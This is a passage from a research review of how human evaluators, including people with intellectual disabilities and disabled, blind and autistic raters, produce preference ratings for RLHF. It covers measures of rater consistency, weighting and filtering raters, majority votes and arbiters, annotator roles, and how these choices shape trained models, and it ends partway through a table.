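A simple model makes these kappas easier to interpret. Suppose a rater attends to a pair with probability *q* and otherwise guesses. When attending, the rater always makes the same choice. The chance of attending both times is q², and if the rater guesses at least once, the two answers match half the time:

P(same answer) = q² + (1 − q²)/2

Chance agreement is one half, so

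kappa = (P(same answer) − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = q²

The mean kappas imply that *q* was about 0.26 for the people with intellectual disabilities and 0.76 for the experts. On 40 repeated pairs, the people with intellectual disabilities would give the same answer about 21 times, barely more than the 20 expected from coin tosses, and the experts would do so about 31 times.

The people with intellectual disabilities chose the right-hand text 63% of the time, although the order of the texts was random. This resembles the habit of choosing the last option. The formula still works, because someone who always presses the right-hand button picks each text half the time when the order is random, and gets a kappa near zero.

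With 40 repeated pairs, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.15, which is roughly how far chance alone typically moves it. The ten values vary less than that, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so there is no good reason to think that the person with 0.30 was really more consistent than the person with −0.05. The group's mean has a standard error of about 0.05, so its true value could be zero or about 0.17, but the gap between the groups is much too large to be due to chance.

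### Does low self-agreement mean poor judgment?

A low *q* could have causes other than the lack of effort that the name "attention" implies. The pairs may have been too alike. Before anyone rated them, trained reviewers had chosen simplifications that were accurate, accessible and preferably equal in information, and participants sometimes struggled to choose because both texts suited them. If a rater sees no difference in some pairs, kappa becomes *t* × q², where *t* is the share of pairs in which the rater does see one. A rater as careful as the experts, with a *q* of 0.76, who noticed a difference in only one pair in eight would also have a kappa of 0.07.

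Fatigue is another possibility. In a later round, the four most consistent people with intellectual disabilities averaged a minute per pair, while the experts took 20 seconds. That pace makes a long session tiring, though it doesn't suggest careless clicking. Comparing self-agreement early and late in each session would help test for fatigue.

The researchers also hid the original sentence from the people with intellectual disabilities to reduce the amount of reading. This probably had little effect on agreement, because two of the experts couldn't see the sentence either, and their kappas were 0.42 and 0.75, compared with 0.76 and 0.38 for the two who could. But two experts per condition are very few, and experts may be better at guessing what a missing sentence said.

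Some people may have understood neither text. In the comprehension study, people from a similar Austrian programme got about half of the questions wrong. Others may have formed an opinion on the spot, noticing the short words the first time and the familiar name the second. Kappa can't distinguish between these explanations, which need different remedies.

### When cleaning the data removes the people

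Researchers often drop raters who contradict themselves. In the German data, any cutoff between 0.31 and 0.37 would keep all four experts and remove all ten people with intellectual disabilities. The remaining ratings would be more consistent, but a dataset meant to record what people with intellectual disabilities find easy would contain only experts' opinions.

Giving inconsistent raters less weight has nearly the same effect as excluding them. If a developer weighted people by kappa and counted negative values as zero, the ten people with intellectual disabilities would have a combined weight of 0.80, about the same as one of the more consistent experts.

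A developer could keep only the most consistent members of the group, as Gao and colleagues did when they used four people's choices for some of their training data. But with standard errors this large, the selection would depend partly on luck. It would also favour people who read well, who may need simplified text the least.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator as a quick check. That is enough to flag someone who answers at random, but not to judge a borderline case. With 20 items, a person whose true kappa is 0.5 has about a one in ten chance of scoring below 0.3. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering on such measures produces better reward models.

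Keeping every answer also causes problems, since guesses dilute the real preferences and habits such as yes-saying bias them. But noisy answers can still be informative when combined. If people with a *q* of 0.26 all preferred the same text, each would choose it 63% of the time, and a majority of 25 such people would pick it about nine times in ten. This requires a shared preference, which the German data don't establish.

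A safer rule is to remove answers before removing people. Developers can drop a rating made two seconds after a long text appeared, or a pair on which nearly everyone contradicts themselves. If they must exclude people, they should report how many members of each group the filter removed. A filter that removes 5% of all raters and 80% of those with intellectual disabilities changes whose opinions the dataset contains.

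### Instructions and the rater's state

Even a careful rater's answers depend on what the researchers asked for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the instructions changed how often red-teaming succeeded, though the red-teamers were AI models. There is also some evidence from people. The American teenagers who tried to break AI systems changed what they tested after a short lesson on bias. Researchers should therefore publish the exact instructions with their results.

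Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could also change which replies raters prefer. Errors tend to cancel out when some raters are unusually harsh and others unusually generous, but raters who have all spent two hours reading abuse may err in the same direction. Hiring more raters would then produce a more precise estimate of the wrong value, and agreement checks wouldn't catch the problem because the raters would agree.

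This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a plan for testing it but have not measured the effect. The nearest evidence is the Korean red-teaming study, in which some participants marked as safe replies that had hurt them. The state of people with chronic pain, fatigue or dementia may change within a day, so a researcher could show them the same items in the morning and late afternoon. If the answers differ, the afternoon ones aren't necessarily wrong, since people also use chatbots when they are tired.

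### Better ways to ask

When harm comes from misunderstanding, a developer can replace the rating with a question about what the person would do. For the reply about the egg, the developer could ask a blind tester how they would check whether it was done. If they say "touch the pan", the reply is dangerous even if they rated it highly. This method requires someone to know the safe answer in advance, and it can't measure shame or loneliness. Säuberli and colleagues also warn that comprehension tests can be demanding, so they suit a few important replies better than thousands of routine ones.

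Reading times can supplement the answers by showing that someone skipped a text, but Säuberli and colleagues found no clear threshold between reading and skipping. Most people who skipped did so only some of the time, which is another reason to discard individual answers rather than all of a person's answers.

Simpler tasks help, but they can introduce new problems. Gao and colleagues suggest showing one text at a time and asking whether it is acceptable, which halves the reading. But yes-or-no questions are prone to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever is asked. To detect it, researchers could ask "Is this safe?" in one session and "Is this dangerous?" about the same reply in another. Someone who says yes both times shows the tendency, and neither question requires them to interpret a negative sentence. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person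 Scores* tested a popular statistical correction for such tendencies and found that it didn't help, so it is better to prevent the problem than to adjust for it later.

Health and disability researchers have experience of making questions easier. *Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability* offered people with intellectual disabilities three answers ("Yes", "Somewhat" and "No"), printed on cards. A five-point scale records more detail than a three-point one only if the person answering can tell the five points apart. In *Self-reported measures in health research for people with intellectual disabilities* (Vlot-van Anrooij, Tobi and colleagues, 2018), co-researchers with intellectual disabilities helped to adapt and test three health questionnaires. Such co-researchers could do the same for a harm-rating form before anyone used it.

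Support during the session can also help. In *Adults with intellectual disabilities’ satisfaction regarding their hospitalization*, breaks and a carer's presence made the questionnaire easier to complete. In *Assisted Cycling in Non-Ambulant Adults with Cerebral Palsy* (2026), every participant could answer for themselves with help from carers and guided interviews, although one needed a choice of yes, no or unknown. The researchers had not validated these measures. A carer's presence might also discourage someone from criticising an AI reply that the carer likes.

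Repeated items are cheap as a check but expensive as a cure. A standard formula from test theory, Spearman-Brown, gives the reliability of an average of *k* answers when a single answer has reliability *r*:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When *r* is 0.07, a person would have to judge the same pair about 18 times to match the reliability of one expert answer. At a minute per judgement, that would take 18 minutes, and boredom would make the answers unreliable long before the end. Finding pairs with a clearer difference would be a much better use of the time.

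Interviews are the best way to find out whether people understand a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria, but only for high-stakes projects, because of the cost. For a panel of ten people with intellectual disabilities, that means interviewing everyone. The interviewer could ask each person to explain the question in their own words, then say what in the reply led to their answer. Someone who chose "harmful" because the reply contained a long word has found a real fault, but it belongs under clarity.

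## When evaluators disagree, whose judgment should count?

Two disabled people can understand a question the same way and still answer it differently. Suppose a wheelchair user asks a chatbot what to pack for a weekend in Rome, and the reply begins, "It's wonderful that you don't let your wheelchair hold you back." One wheelchair user rates the reply as pitying and another as kind. A developer who wants a single label has to choose between their judgments or find a good reason not to.

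Knowing why two evaluators disagree helps in deciding whose judgment should count. One may have made an error, such as misreading the reply. They may belong to groups that tend to see some remarks differently, as disabled Americans and disabled Indians did when they scored the comment "It's amazing how positive you are!" Or their personal tastes and histories may differ, in which case no demographic label will explain the disagreement.

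The developer can check for mistakes by showing both raters the reply again and asking for their reasons. Distinguishing group differences from individual ones takes many more raters.

### Do members of a group agree with each other?

Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google study in which 123 Americans all judged the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters looked for harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of policy. The researchers then excluded 19 raters, for example because they had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. This removed the most obvious errors and left 104 raters.

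Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used these ratings to test a method for finding groups with a shared view. They counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater who had reported any problem with it. *In-group cohesion* is how much the members of a group agree with one another, measured here with Krippendorff's alpha. *Cross-group cohesion* is how much they agree with everyone else, measured with a version of alpha that pairs each member with an outsider. Dividing one by the other gives

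group association = in-group cohesion / cross-group cohesion

A value of 1 means group membership makes no difference to agreement. Members agree with each other more than with outsiders when the value is above 1, and less when it is below 1. To check whether a value could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic details among the raters and counted how often these random groups produced a more extreme value.

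| Group in DICES | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Gen Z | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.97 |
| Millennials | 0.189 | 0.179 | 1.05 |
| Gen X and older | 0.166 | 0.171 | 0.98 |

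The association values in the first five rows were statistically significant, but only the one for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. There were just nine White men and nine Asian women. None of the age groups differed significantly from chance.

White men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, and Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the group's strong internal agreement to this. Members of a group can agree because they share knowledge or because they overlook the same things. Sighted raters would probably agree strongly about the hot-pan advice, so internal agreement is no reason to trust one group's judgment over another's.

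The finding about age is of little use for understanding older adults, because the oldest band in DICES grouped people in their forties with everyone older. The researchers got a different result from a second dataset, D3, which contains 4,554 social media posts rated for offensiveness by more than 4,000 people in 21 countries. The association was 1.07 for raters aged 18 to 30, 0.85 for those aged 30 to 50, and almost exactly 1 for those over 50, which on its own would suggest that the over-50s had no distinctive view. But for over-50s in the "Sinosphere", meaning China and culturally related countries, it was 2.23, the highest of any group.

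Even those older Sinosphere raters had an in-group alpha of only 0.137. They agreed with each other much more than with outsiders, but barely more than chance would predict. GRASP can't show why, because careless raters and careful raters with firm but different opinions both lower a group's cohesion. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two needs further work.

A newer study of the same posts, *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026), confirms that disagreement is common. Raters were unanimous on only 0.5% of the D3 posts, and on average 47% of a post's raters disagreed with the majority label. In three other datasets, with fewer raters per item, that average was between 26% and 35%. The study also compared the raters with four AI models, all of which consistently diverged from people in sub-Saharan Africa. Group patterns therefore appear in averages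 over many people, but an average may be a very poor guide to one person's judgment.

### A profile is a poor guide to a person

If group membership strongly shaped people's judgments, knowing a rater's demographics should help a model predict their ratings. The experiments on simulated raters showed that prompting a model with a profile often fails, but those models had no examples to learn from. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether training would help. They combined five datasets, including DICES, for a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The ratings covered 21,632 texts and measured qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text, and ran each main experiment 30 times to average out chance variation.

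The researchers gave the model the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the text with an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or the text with both.

| Information added to the text | Effect for raters seen in training | Effect for new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Small improvement | Almost none |
| ID number | Much larger improvement | Almost none |
| Both | About the same as the ID number alone | Almost none |

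An ID number can't help with a new rater, because the model has no past ratings to connect it to. Demographics should have helped if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to rate. They didn't, so Orlikowski and colleagues looked at where the small improvement in the first row came from. It came mostly from raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, because the model had been using the profile to identify individual raters. The researchers found no consistent gain for people who shared a common profile.

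This counts strongly against using a few demographic facts to stand in for a person, but it doesn't show that background never matters. All the raters were American, the four attributes did not include disability, and most of the texts had no special connection with the person rating them. Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that background matters most when the content concerns the rater's own group, and nobody has run their test on blind raters and kitchen advice. They also cite an earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics helped more than identity did. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that uses both the annotator's identity and their demographics, along with the text.

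Orlikowski and colleagues link the weak results for demographics to the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of drawing a conclusion about an individual from an average for their group. If 60% of wheelchair users and 40% of other people found the Rome reply pitying, a large survey would easily detect the difference. But anyone who assumed that a particular wheelchair user found the reply pitying would be wrong 40% of the time. If the two groups were the same size, group membership would explain only 4% of the variation in people's answers.

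The opposite mistake is to treat one person's answer as the group's view. In the same example, a wheelchair user chosen at random has a 60% chance of holding the majority view. A majority vote among three would match that view about 65% of the time, and a vote among 25 about 85% of the time. Even if every wheelchair user were counted, 40% would disagree with the result.

One disabled rater can be enough to expose a danger, but is too few to show what disabled people think. If a blind cook explains why nobody should touch a hot pan, anyone can check the reason, and it doesn't get stronger if 24 other blind cooks repeat it. A wheelchair user who says "this feels pitying to me" accurately describes one person's reaction, but finding out how many others feel the same requires a sample.

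### Majority votes and arbiters

Developers often settle disputes by majority vote. The usual defence is a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, which shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, so voting works badly for harms that most people don't recognise. If only 30% of ordinary raters would notice the danger in the hot-pan reply, a majority of three would catch it 22% of the time, and a majority of eleven 8% of the time. There may be no correct answer about the Rome reply, in which case a vote only shows which opinion is more common.

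Adjudication gives the dispute to another judge, which helps only if that person is well placed to decide it. In *DisaBench*, the judge who settled disputes between disabled annotators was not disabled. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, used a more careful procedure. Two annotators rated whether the model had broken a given rule in each conversation, on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

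The arbiters typically weighed both arguments and wrote something like a short verdict. The explanations also showed that some disputes came from unclear instructions. For instance, annotators disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke the rule, and about whether to blame the model when a user had tricked it. Developers can fix such disagreements by rewriting the instructions, but votes alone would not have revealed the cause. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues ask crowdworkers for another kind of explanation, a reflection on how their social position shapes their judgments.

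An AI model would be a cheap but risky arbiter. Lai and colleagues found that when a model chose a label that no human rater had given, the larger of their four models were more confident than the smaller ones. Even the larger ones had only seven or eight billion parameters, so today's best models may behave differently. A developer could check for this problem by counting how often the AI arbiter's ruling matches neither side.

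### Asking the group concerned

*STAR* also tested whether it matters who judges. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models and tried to make it break its rules. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the researchers told participants which group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Annotators from that group then judged most of these conversations, and people from outside it judged some for comparison.

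Weidinger and colleagues found that members of the targeted group judged the model to have broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper gives 30% in the text but 39% in a table, which also lists outsiders at 41% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes. The gap is therefore probably nearer 5 percentage points than 15. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech (50% for group members, 41% for outsiders) but not for stereotypes (44% and 41%).

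Members of the group more often objected when the model alluded to them indirectly or used a "positive" stereotype, which is close to what happens in the Rome reply. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Because outsiders noticed different problems, and not simply fewer, a panel with both kinds of rater would catch more than either kind alone.

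*STAR* did not match raters by disability or age. It also had no independent measure of harm, so the higher rate among group members shows greater sensitivity but not necessarily greater accuracy. Its reasoning applies best to replies that plainly concern one narrowly defined group. Matching can't help resolve the Rome dispute, because both raters already belong to the right group.

### Weighting people by their attitudes

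Another option is to give some members of a group more weight than others. Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues tried this in *Annotator Positionality as Signal* (2026), using 2,120 sentences from the *AUTALIC* dataset (2024) that annotators had labelled as ableist or not ableist towards autistic people. The dataset's nine annotators were undergraduate volunteers in the United States. At least three described themselves as neurodivergent, and some had volunteered because they cared deeply about the subject.

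Each annotator took three tests. One measured autistic traits, one measured openly stated acceptance of autistic people, and one used reaction times to measure unconscious associations with autism. The researchers put the results on a common scale and averaged them:

trust = (autistic traits + acceptance + lack of implicit bias) / 3

They divided each person's trust score by the average for their annotation team, which gave weights from 0.88 to 1.17. A sentence counted as ableist if the weighted average of its labels (1 for "ableist", 0 for "not ableist") was above 0.5.

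These weights are too similar to change many results. In a team of three, two people with the lowest weight would still outvote one person with the highest, by 1.76 to 1.17. Three would likewise outvote two in a team of five, so with yes-or-no labels the weights would mostly break ties. Rizvi and colleagues compared the labels with those of eight AI models, each prompted in seven ways. Switching from majority labels to weighted ones lowered the models' agreement with the humans by an average of 0.012 on the kappa scale. Agreement fell in 84% of the 56 comparisons, but the ranking of the models stayed almost unchanged. Rizvi and colleagues conclude that majority voting systematically underrepresents autistic and autism-accepting views, but so small a shift is weak support for that claim.

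They also defend the weighting by pointing out that the most biased annotators agreed with each other no better than chance (kappa 0.016), while those with the most autistic traits had a kappa of 0.208. But one of the biased annotators gave a non-neutral label to 99.3% of the items, compared with 28% to 44% for everyone else. That person may have misunderstood the task or stopped paying attention. An ordinary quality check would have caught this without measuring anyone's attitudes.

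A deeper worry is that choosing raters by attitude assumes the answer. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much the same team, mentions that the acceptance questionnaire includes a question about whether autistic people should be allowed to have children. If annotators then have to label a sentence saying that autistic people should not be allowed to, they are answering almost the same question twice, so giving more weight to those with high acceptance scores nearly guarantees the label "ableist".

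The circularity matters little for a sentence like that. Someone who would forbid autistic people to have children is a poor judge of what harms them, and few developers would want that person's vote to count equally. It matters more for sentences that divide people who all accept autistic people. Some autistic people call themselves "aspies" and others think the word outdated, and acceptance scores can't be used to decide who is right. An autistic person who wants treatment for some of their difficulties might also score lower on acceptance and lose influence over labels about their own condition. When Rizvi and colleagues weighted people by autistic traits alone, the labels were not significantly stricter than those from a majority vote, so their result depended on the attitude tests.

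Annotators' attitudes affect their labels. *Whose truth is it anyway* reports an experiment in the Netherlands, closely replicated in the United States, in which annotators' political ideology and knowledge could interfere with how they judged political stances. Selecting annotators by knowledge is safer than selecting them by attitude, because a knowledge test has right answers that don't depend on the labels. Anyone who selects by attitude could check for circularity by testing whether the highly weighted raters predict the judgments of autistic people outside the project. *Beyond Keywords* had two autistic graduate students label sentences but kept only the 283 on which they fully agreed after discussion. This gives a clean test set but leaves out the sentences on which autistic people differ.

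### What is the rater there to do?

All these methods assume that the developer knows what the raters' answers are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say, and distinguishes three roles. Annotators may *extend* the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may supply *evidence* about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold *authority*, meaning that who they are gives the developer a reason to act on their decision, whether or not the decision is correct.

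The table applies this to the Rome reply. For the last two rows, Coyne rules out agreement scores as a test but doesn't name a replacement, so the tests given there are suggestions.

| Role | Who should judge | How to combine the answers | Test of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who apply the designers' rules accurately | The designers overrule mistakes | Agreement with the designers' own labels |
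| Evidence about a fact | People well placed to know it | Settle on the best-supported answer | Agreement between raters, and what happens to users |
| Evidence about a group's views | A representative sample of the group | Report the share on each side | Whether a fresh sample gives a similar share |
| Authority | A randomly chosen, representative panel that the developer has agreed to obey | A fair rule, fixed in advance | Whether the selection was fair and the developer complied |

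If the designers have a rule against praising users for ordinary activities, both wheelchair users judge whether the reply breaks that rule, and it plainly does. The one who finds the reply kind can say so and still give it the same label as the other. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers.

This role keeps responsibility clear, since the company can't blame its annotators for a rule it wrote. Coyne also thinks companies have some right to decide how their own products talk. But extension doesn't protect against designers who are wrong. If they think the compliment is charming, they will correct the rater who objects, and may drop that rater for disagreeing too often. A developer who hires disabled people only to apply rules that non-disabled people wrote ignores what its disabled raters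 know.

If the question is factual, such as whether compliments like this make wheelchair users less likely to come back with another question, the two raters' judgments are evidence. Their weight depends on what each rater knows, and data on what users actually do could outweigh both. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can often see harms that outsiders can't anticipate. On that view, the developer needs a wide variety of raters, to cover many kinds of harm, more than it needs a pool that mirrors the population.

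If the question is what wheelchair users think of the compliment, neither rater is mistaken. Both ratings count toward the answer, which is the percentage of wheelchair users who hold each view. Low agreement then reflects differences of opinion within the group rather than bad data.

Even if 60% find the compliment pitying, the developer still has to decide how to weigh their interests against those of the other 40%. The developer might reason that people who like the compliment would lose very little without it, while keeping it would insult the rest, but that is a value judgment that survey results can't settle. People can also misjudge what harms them. A lonely teenager who enjoys a possessive chatbot, for example, may not recognize that it is harming them.

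Being hired by a company does not give two wheelchair users authority over a chatbot, and Coyne makes the same point about any lone annotator. A panel might have authority if its members were chosen at random to represent the people they decide for, and if the company had agreed to be bound by its decisions. If such a panel votes 12 to 8 against compliments of this kind, the company should remove the compliments even if its designers like them, and the eight who lost have a reason to accept the result because the procedure was fair.

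Coyne has in mind a panel that represents the general population. Its non-disabled members could outvote its disabled members on every question about disability. Majority rule is easier to accept for people who win some of the votes, but disabled people would be in the minority on all of these questions. A panel of only disabled people would avoid this, but its authority would need a different basis, such as the principle that those most affected by a decision should make it. Someone would still have to decide whether carers, or people who expect to become disabled, are affected enough to join.

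Coyne advises choosing a role for each kind of question instead of using one process for everything. Factual accuracy calls for evidence from people who know, offensiveness for evidence about community standards, and political controversy for authority. The designers may settle matters of style themselves. A designer who classifies the compliment in the Rome reply as a matter of style can therefore decide alone, but has to ask wheelchair users if it is classified as a matter of offensiveness. This gives whoever classifies the questions a good deal of power, and Coyne's framework cannot resolve which role should decide the classification.

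### Mixing the roles

A panel of evaluators could plausibly both supply evidence and hold authority. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight because jurors try to find the truth and because the court picks them at random. *STAR* seems to assign both roles to members of a targeted group, since it argues that they know more about prejudice against them and that their judgment is more legitimate.

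Extension and authority can't be combined, because a company that screens its panel for agreement with its own staff removes the independence that would give the panel authority. Weighting people by attitude has the same problem. It may be a defensible way to find better witnesses, but if a legislature gave extra votes to members with the right opinions, those who lost would have no obligation to accept the result.

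Vague instructions mix the roles by accident. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this does not specify whose idea of harmless they should use. If one of the wheelchair users answered for the company and the other answered personally, their ratings would conflict even though they agreed about the reply. Arbitration would not help until the developer said which question it was asking.

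### Can children hold authority?

Giving evaluators the final say is hardest to defend when they are children. In the American experiment on chatbot styles, most adolescents preferred the chatbot that promised to always be there. If their vote were binding, the developer would have to build that chatbot, even if later research showed that it made lonely children dependent. The Convention on the Rights of the Child requires adults to weigh children's views but does not make those views binding.

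Coyne notes that authority need not come with unlimited discretion, so adults could still give children real authority within limits. Adults might forbid a chatbot to promise constant company, then let a panel of 12-year-olds decide how it greets them, whether it uses slang, and which of several safe answers sounds least patronising. But adults might draw the limits so tightly that the panel has nothing important left to decide. Publishing the limits before the panel meets would at least let others see whether this had happened.

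The same argument is much weaker for adults with intellectual disabilities or early dementia. If they have a right to make mistakes, as the UN disability committee insists, the chance that they will choose badly is no reason to give them only an advisory role. A supporter who has no vote could help them follow the discussion.

### When consultation is a show

Critics of participatory projects say that consulting people without giving them power is just for show. A company might invite disabled people to a workshop, photograph it, and then release the model it had already planned to release. Coyne describes a version of this, *misattribution*, in which a company presents its annotators as independent experts or representatives while its staff keep the final say. If the model then harms someone, part of the blame seems to fall on the people the company consulted, which Coyne suggests calling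 "responsibility laundering".

The charge doesn't apply to every consultation in which participants lack a vote. When a doctor asks a patient where it hurts, the consultation is genuine even though the doctor decides on the treatment, because the answer can change the decision. Similarly, it is fair to ask raters for evidence without giving them power over the decision, provided that the developer tells them they won't have that power and their evidence can change the product.

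A developer could show this by stating in advance what result would lead to a change, such as removing the compliment if more than a third of wheelchair users find it pitying. It could then publish the result and what it did in response. To give a panel authority, it would also have to give up the right to ignore the panel's vote, perhaps by contract. Few companies would agree to that for a whole model, but it is a small commitment for one sentence in a packing list.

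## What do models learn from these evaluators?

A panel can vote on a single sentence, but a developer training a model has thousands of disagreements to settle and usually lets the reward model combine the conflicting judgments. This can cancel out a small group's judgments even when its members answered carefully.

### One rater in ten

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to submit an online form without mentioning a disability. Reply A tells them to click the green button at the bottom of the page. Reply B explains how to reach the button with the Tab key. Nine in ten raters are sighted, and they prefer A with probability 0.8. The rest are blind, and they prefer B with probability 0.9.

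If the developer pools all the answers, the share preferring A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards turns that share, P, into the gap that the reward model will learn:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

| Training data | Share preferring A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted raters only | 0.80 | +1.4 |
| Everyone, pooled | 0.73 | +1.0 |
| Blind raters only | 0.10 | −2.2 |
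| Equal numbers of answers from each group | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| Equal numbers, but half the blind raters' answers are guesses | 0.55 | +0.2 |

Adding the blind raters narrows the gap from 1.4 to 1.0, but A remains well ahead. Blind raters would have to supply about 43% of the comparisons to erase A's lead. If half of their answers were guesses, perhaps because the rating page worked badly with a screen reader, they would have to supply 60%. A developer could therefore give blind raters as much weight as everyone else combined, and a badly built form could still prevent their knowledge from changing the result.

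Training then exaggerates the result. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, the best solution to the RLHF objective gives A a probability of sigmoid(gap / β). Gao and colleagues set β to 0.1 when they trained text-simplification models. At that value, the model chooses A 88% of the time when the gap is +0.2 and 12% of the time when it is −0.2. Real training may stop short of this solution, but raters who split 55 to 45 can still produce a model that chooses the majority's answer much more than 55% of the time.

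The formula also counts each answer as one choice, however much the worse reply would affect the person answering. Reply B delays a sighted person by a few seconds, while reply A may leave a blind person unable to submit the form.

### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of raters matters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot replies on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the replies came from a model without safety filters, so raters saw a lot they could object to.

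The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

| Whose ratings trained the model | Quality measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | 3.4 points lower |

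The differences are in percentage points. They were statistically significant, and training on one quality had no clear effect on the other.

An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1 and classified it as emotionally aware or not. Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on average. No participants rated the trained models, so the study shows that a group's ratings change a model, but not that the group likes the change. Black participants had found the original replies more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on GPT-4o-mini's measure of emotional awareness. Those models may have been less emotionally aware, or GPT-4o-mini's classifications may not match Black participants' idea of emotional awareness. Asking Black users to compare the models would have helped show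 which explanation is right.

The way the researchers built the training pairs adds some doubt. DPO needs two replies to the same prompt, but participants had rated replies one at a time, so the researchers paired a higher-rated reply with a lower-rated one. Each person saw only five replies drawn at random from about 1,760, so few can have seen two replies to the same prompt. Many pairs therefore probably compare ratings from different people, and the "better" reply may have scored higher only because its rater was more generous.

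Agreement within the groups was modest, with alpha for toxicity ranging from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. So a model trained on women's ratings, for example, learns from women who often disagree.

### Keeping the disagreement

Design choices had larger effects than the choice of group. Ali and colleagues used five methods to settle disagreements in the same set of toxicity ratings, trained models on the results, and measured how much toxicity fell on a scale from 0 to 1.

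| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did. This 8.4-point difference is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

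Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The second conclusion is plausible, but their result has a simpler explanation. Each reply had about three raters choosing from five options, so there was often no majority. The researchers broke these ties at random, which helps to explain why majority voting did little better than using one rater's answer. A vote among 25 people might have done much better.

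The amount of data also differed. Raters disagreed about 85% of the time, so keeping only unanimous items discarded most of the data, while keeping every rating gave the models about three labels per reply instead of one. The amount of data can't fully explain the results, because averaging also leaves one label per reply and did almost as well as keeping every rating. But averaging mostly loses minority views. If one person strongly agrees that a reply is toxic and two strongly disagree, the rounded average is "disagree".

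Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than training on a yes-or-no version of the same ratings. DPO, which learns from pairs of responses, reduced it about eight times as much as GRPO, which learns from scores. Developers who carefully balance their panel of raters could lose much of the benefit if they then choose a poor method.

These findings may not apply to vulnerable evaluators, because everyone in the study was an adult and the survey did not ask about disability. Keeping every rating also means keeping the ones that were guesses.

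Ali and colleagues report that participants aged 51 to 60 had 40.6% lower odds of finding the replies helpful than those aged 18 to 30. If half of the younger group agreed that a reply was helpful, about 37% of the older group would. Only 94 people were in this older group, and the 46 people over 60 showed no such effect, so ratings of helpfulness did not fall steadily with age. The researchers did not train models on different age groups' ratings because age had no consistent effect on ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness. The over-60s had in any case supplied only 230 ratings of each quality.

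### Simplified texts that their readers did not prefer

Gao and colleagues trained each of three German text-simplification models twice from the same starting point, once on the choices of people with intellectual disabilities and once on the choices of experts. Both groups had judged the same 3,009 pairs of texts. The table averages the results for the three models.

| | Before preference training | Trained on choices of people with intellectual disabilities | Trained on experts' choices |
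|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (4 is very simple, 15 very complex) | 6.2 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
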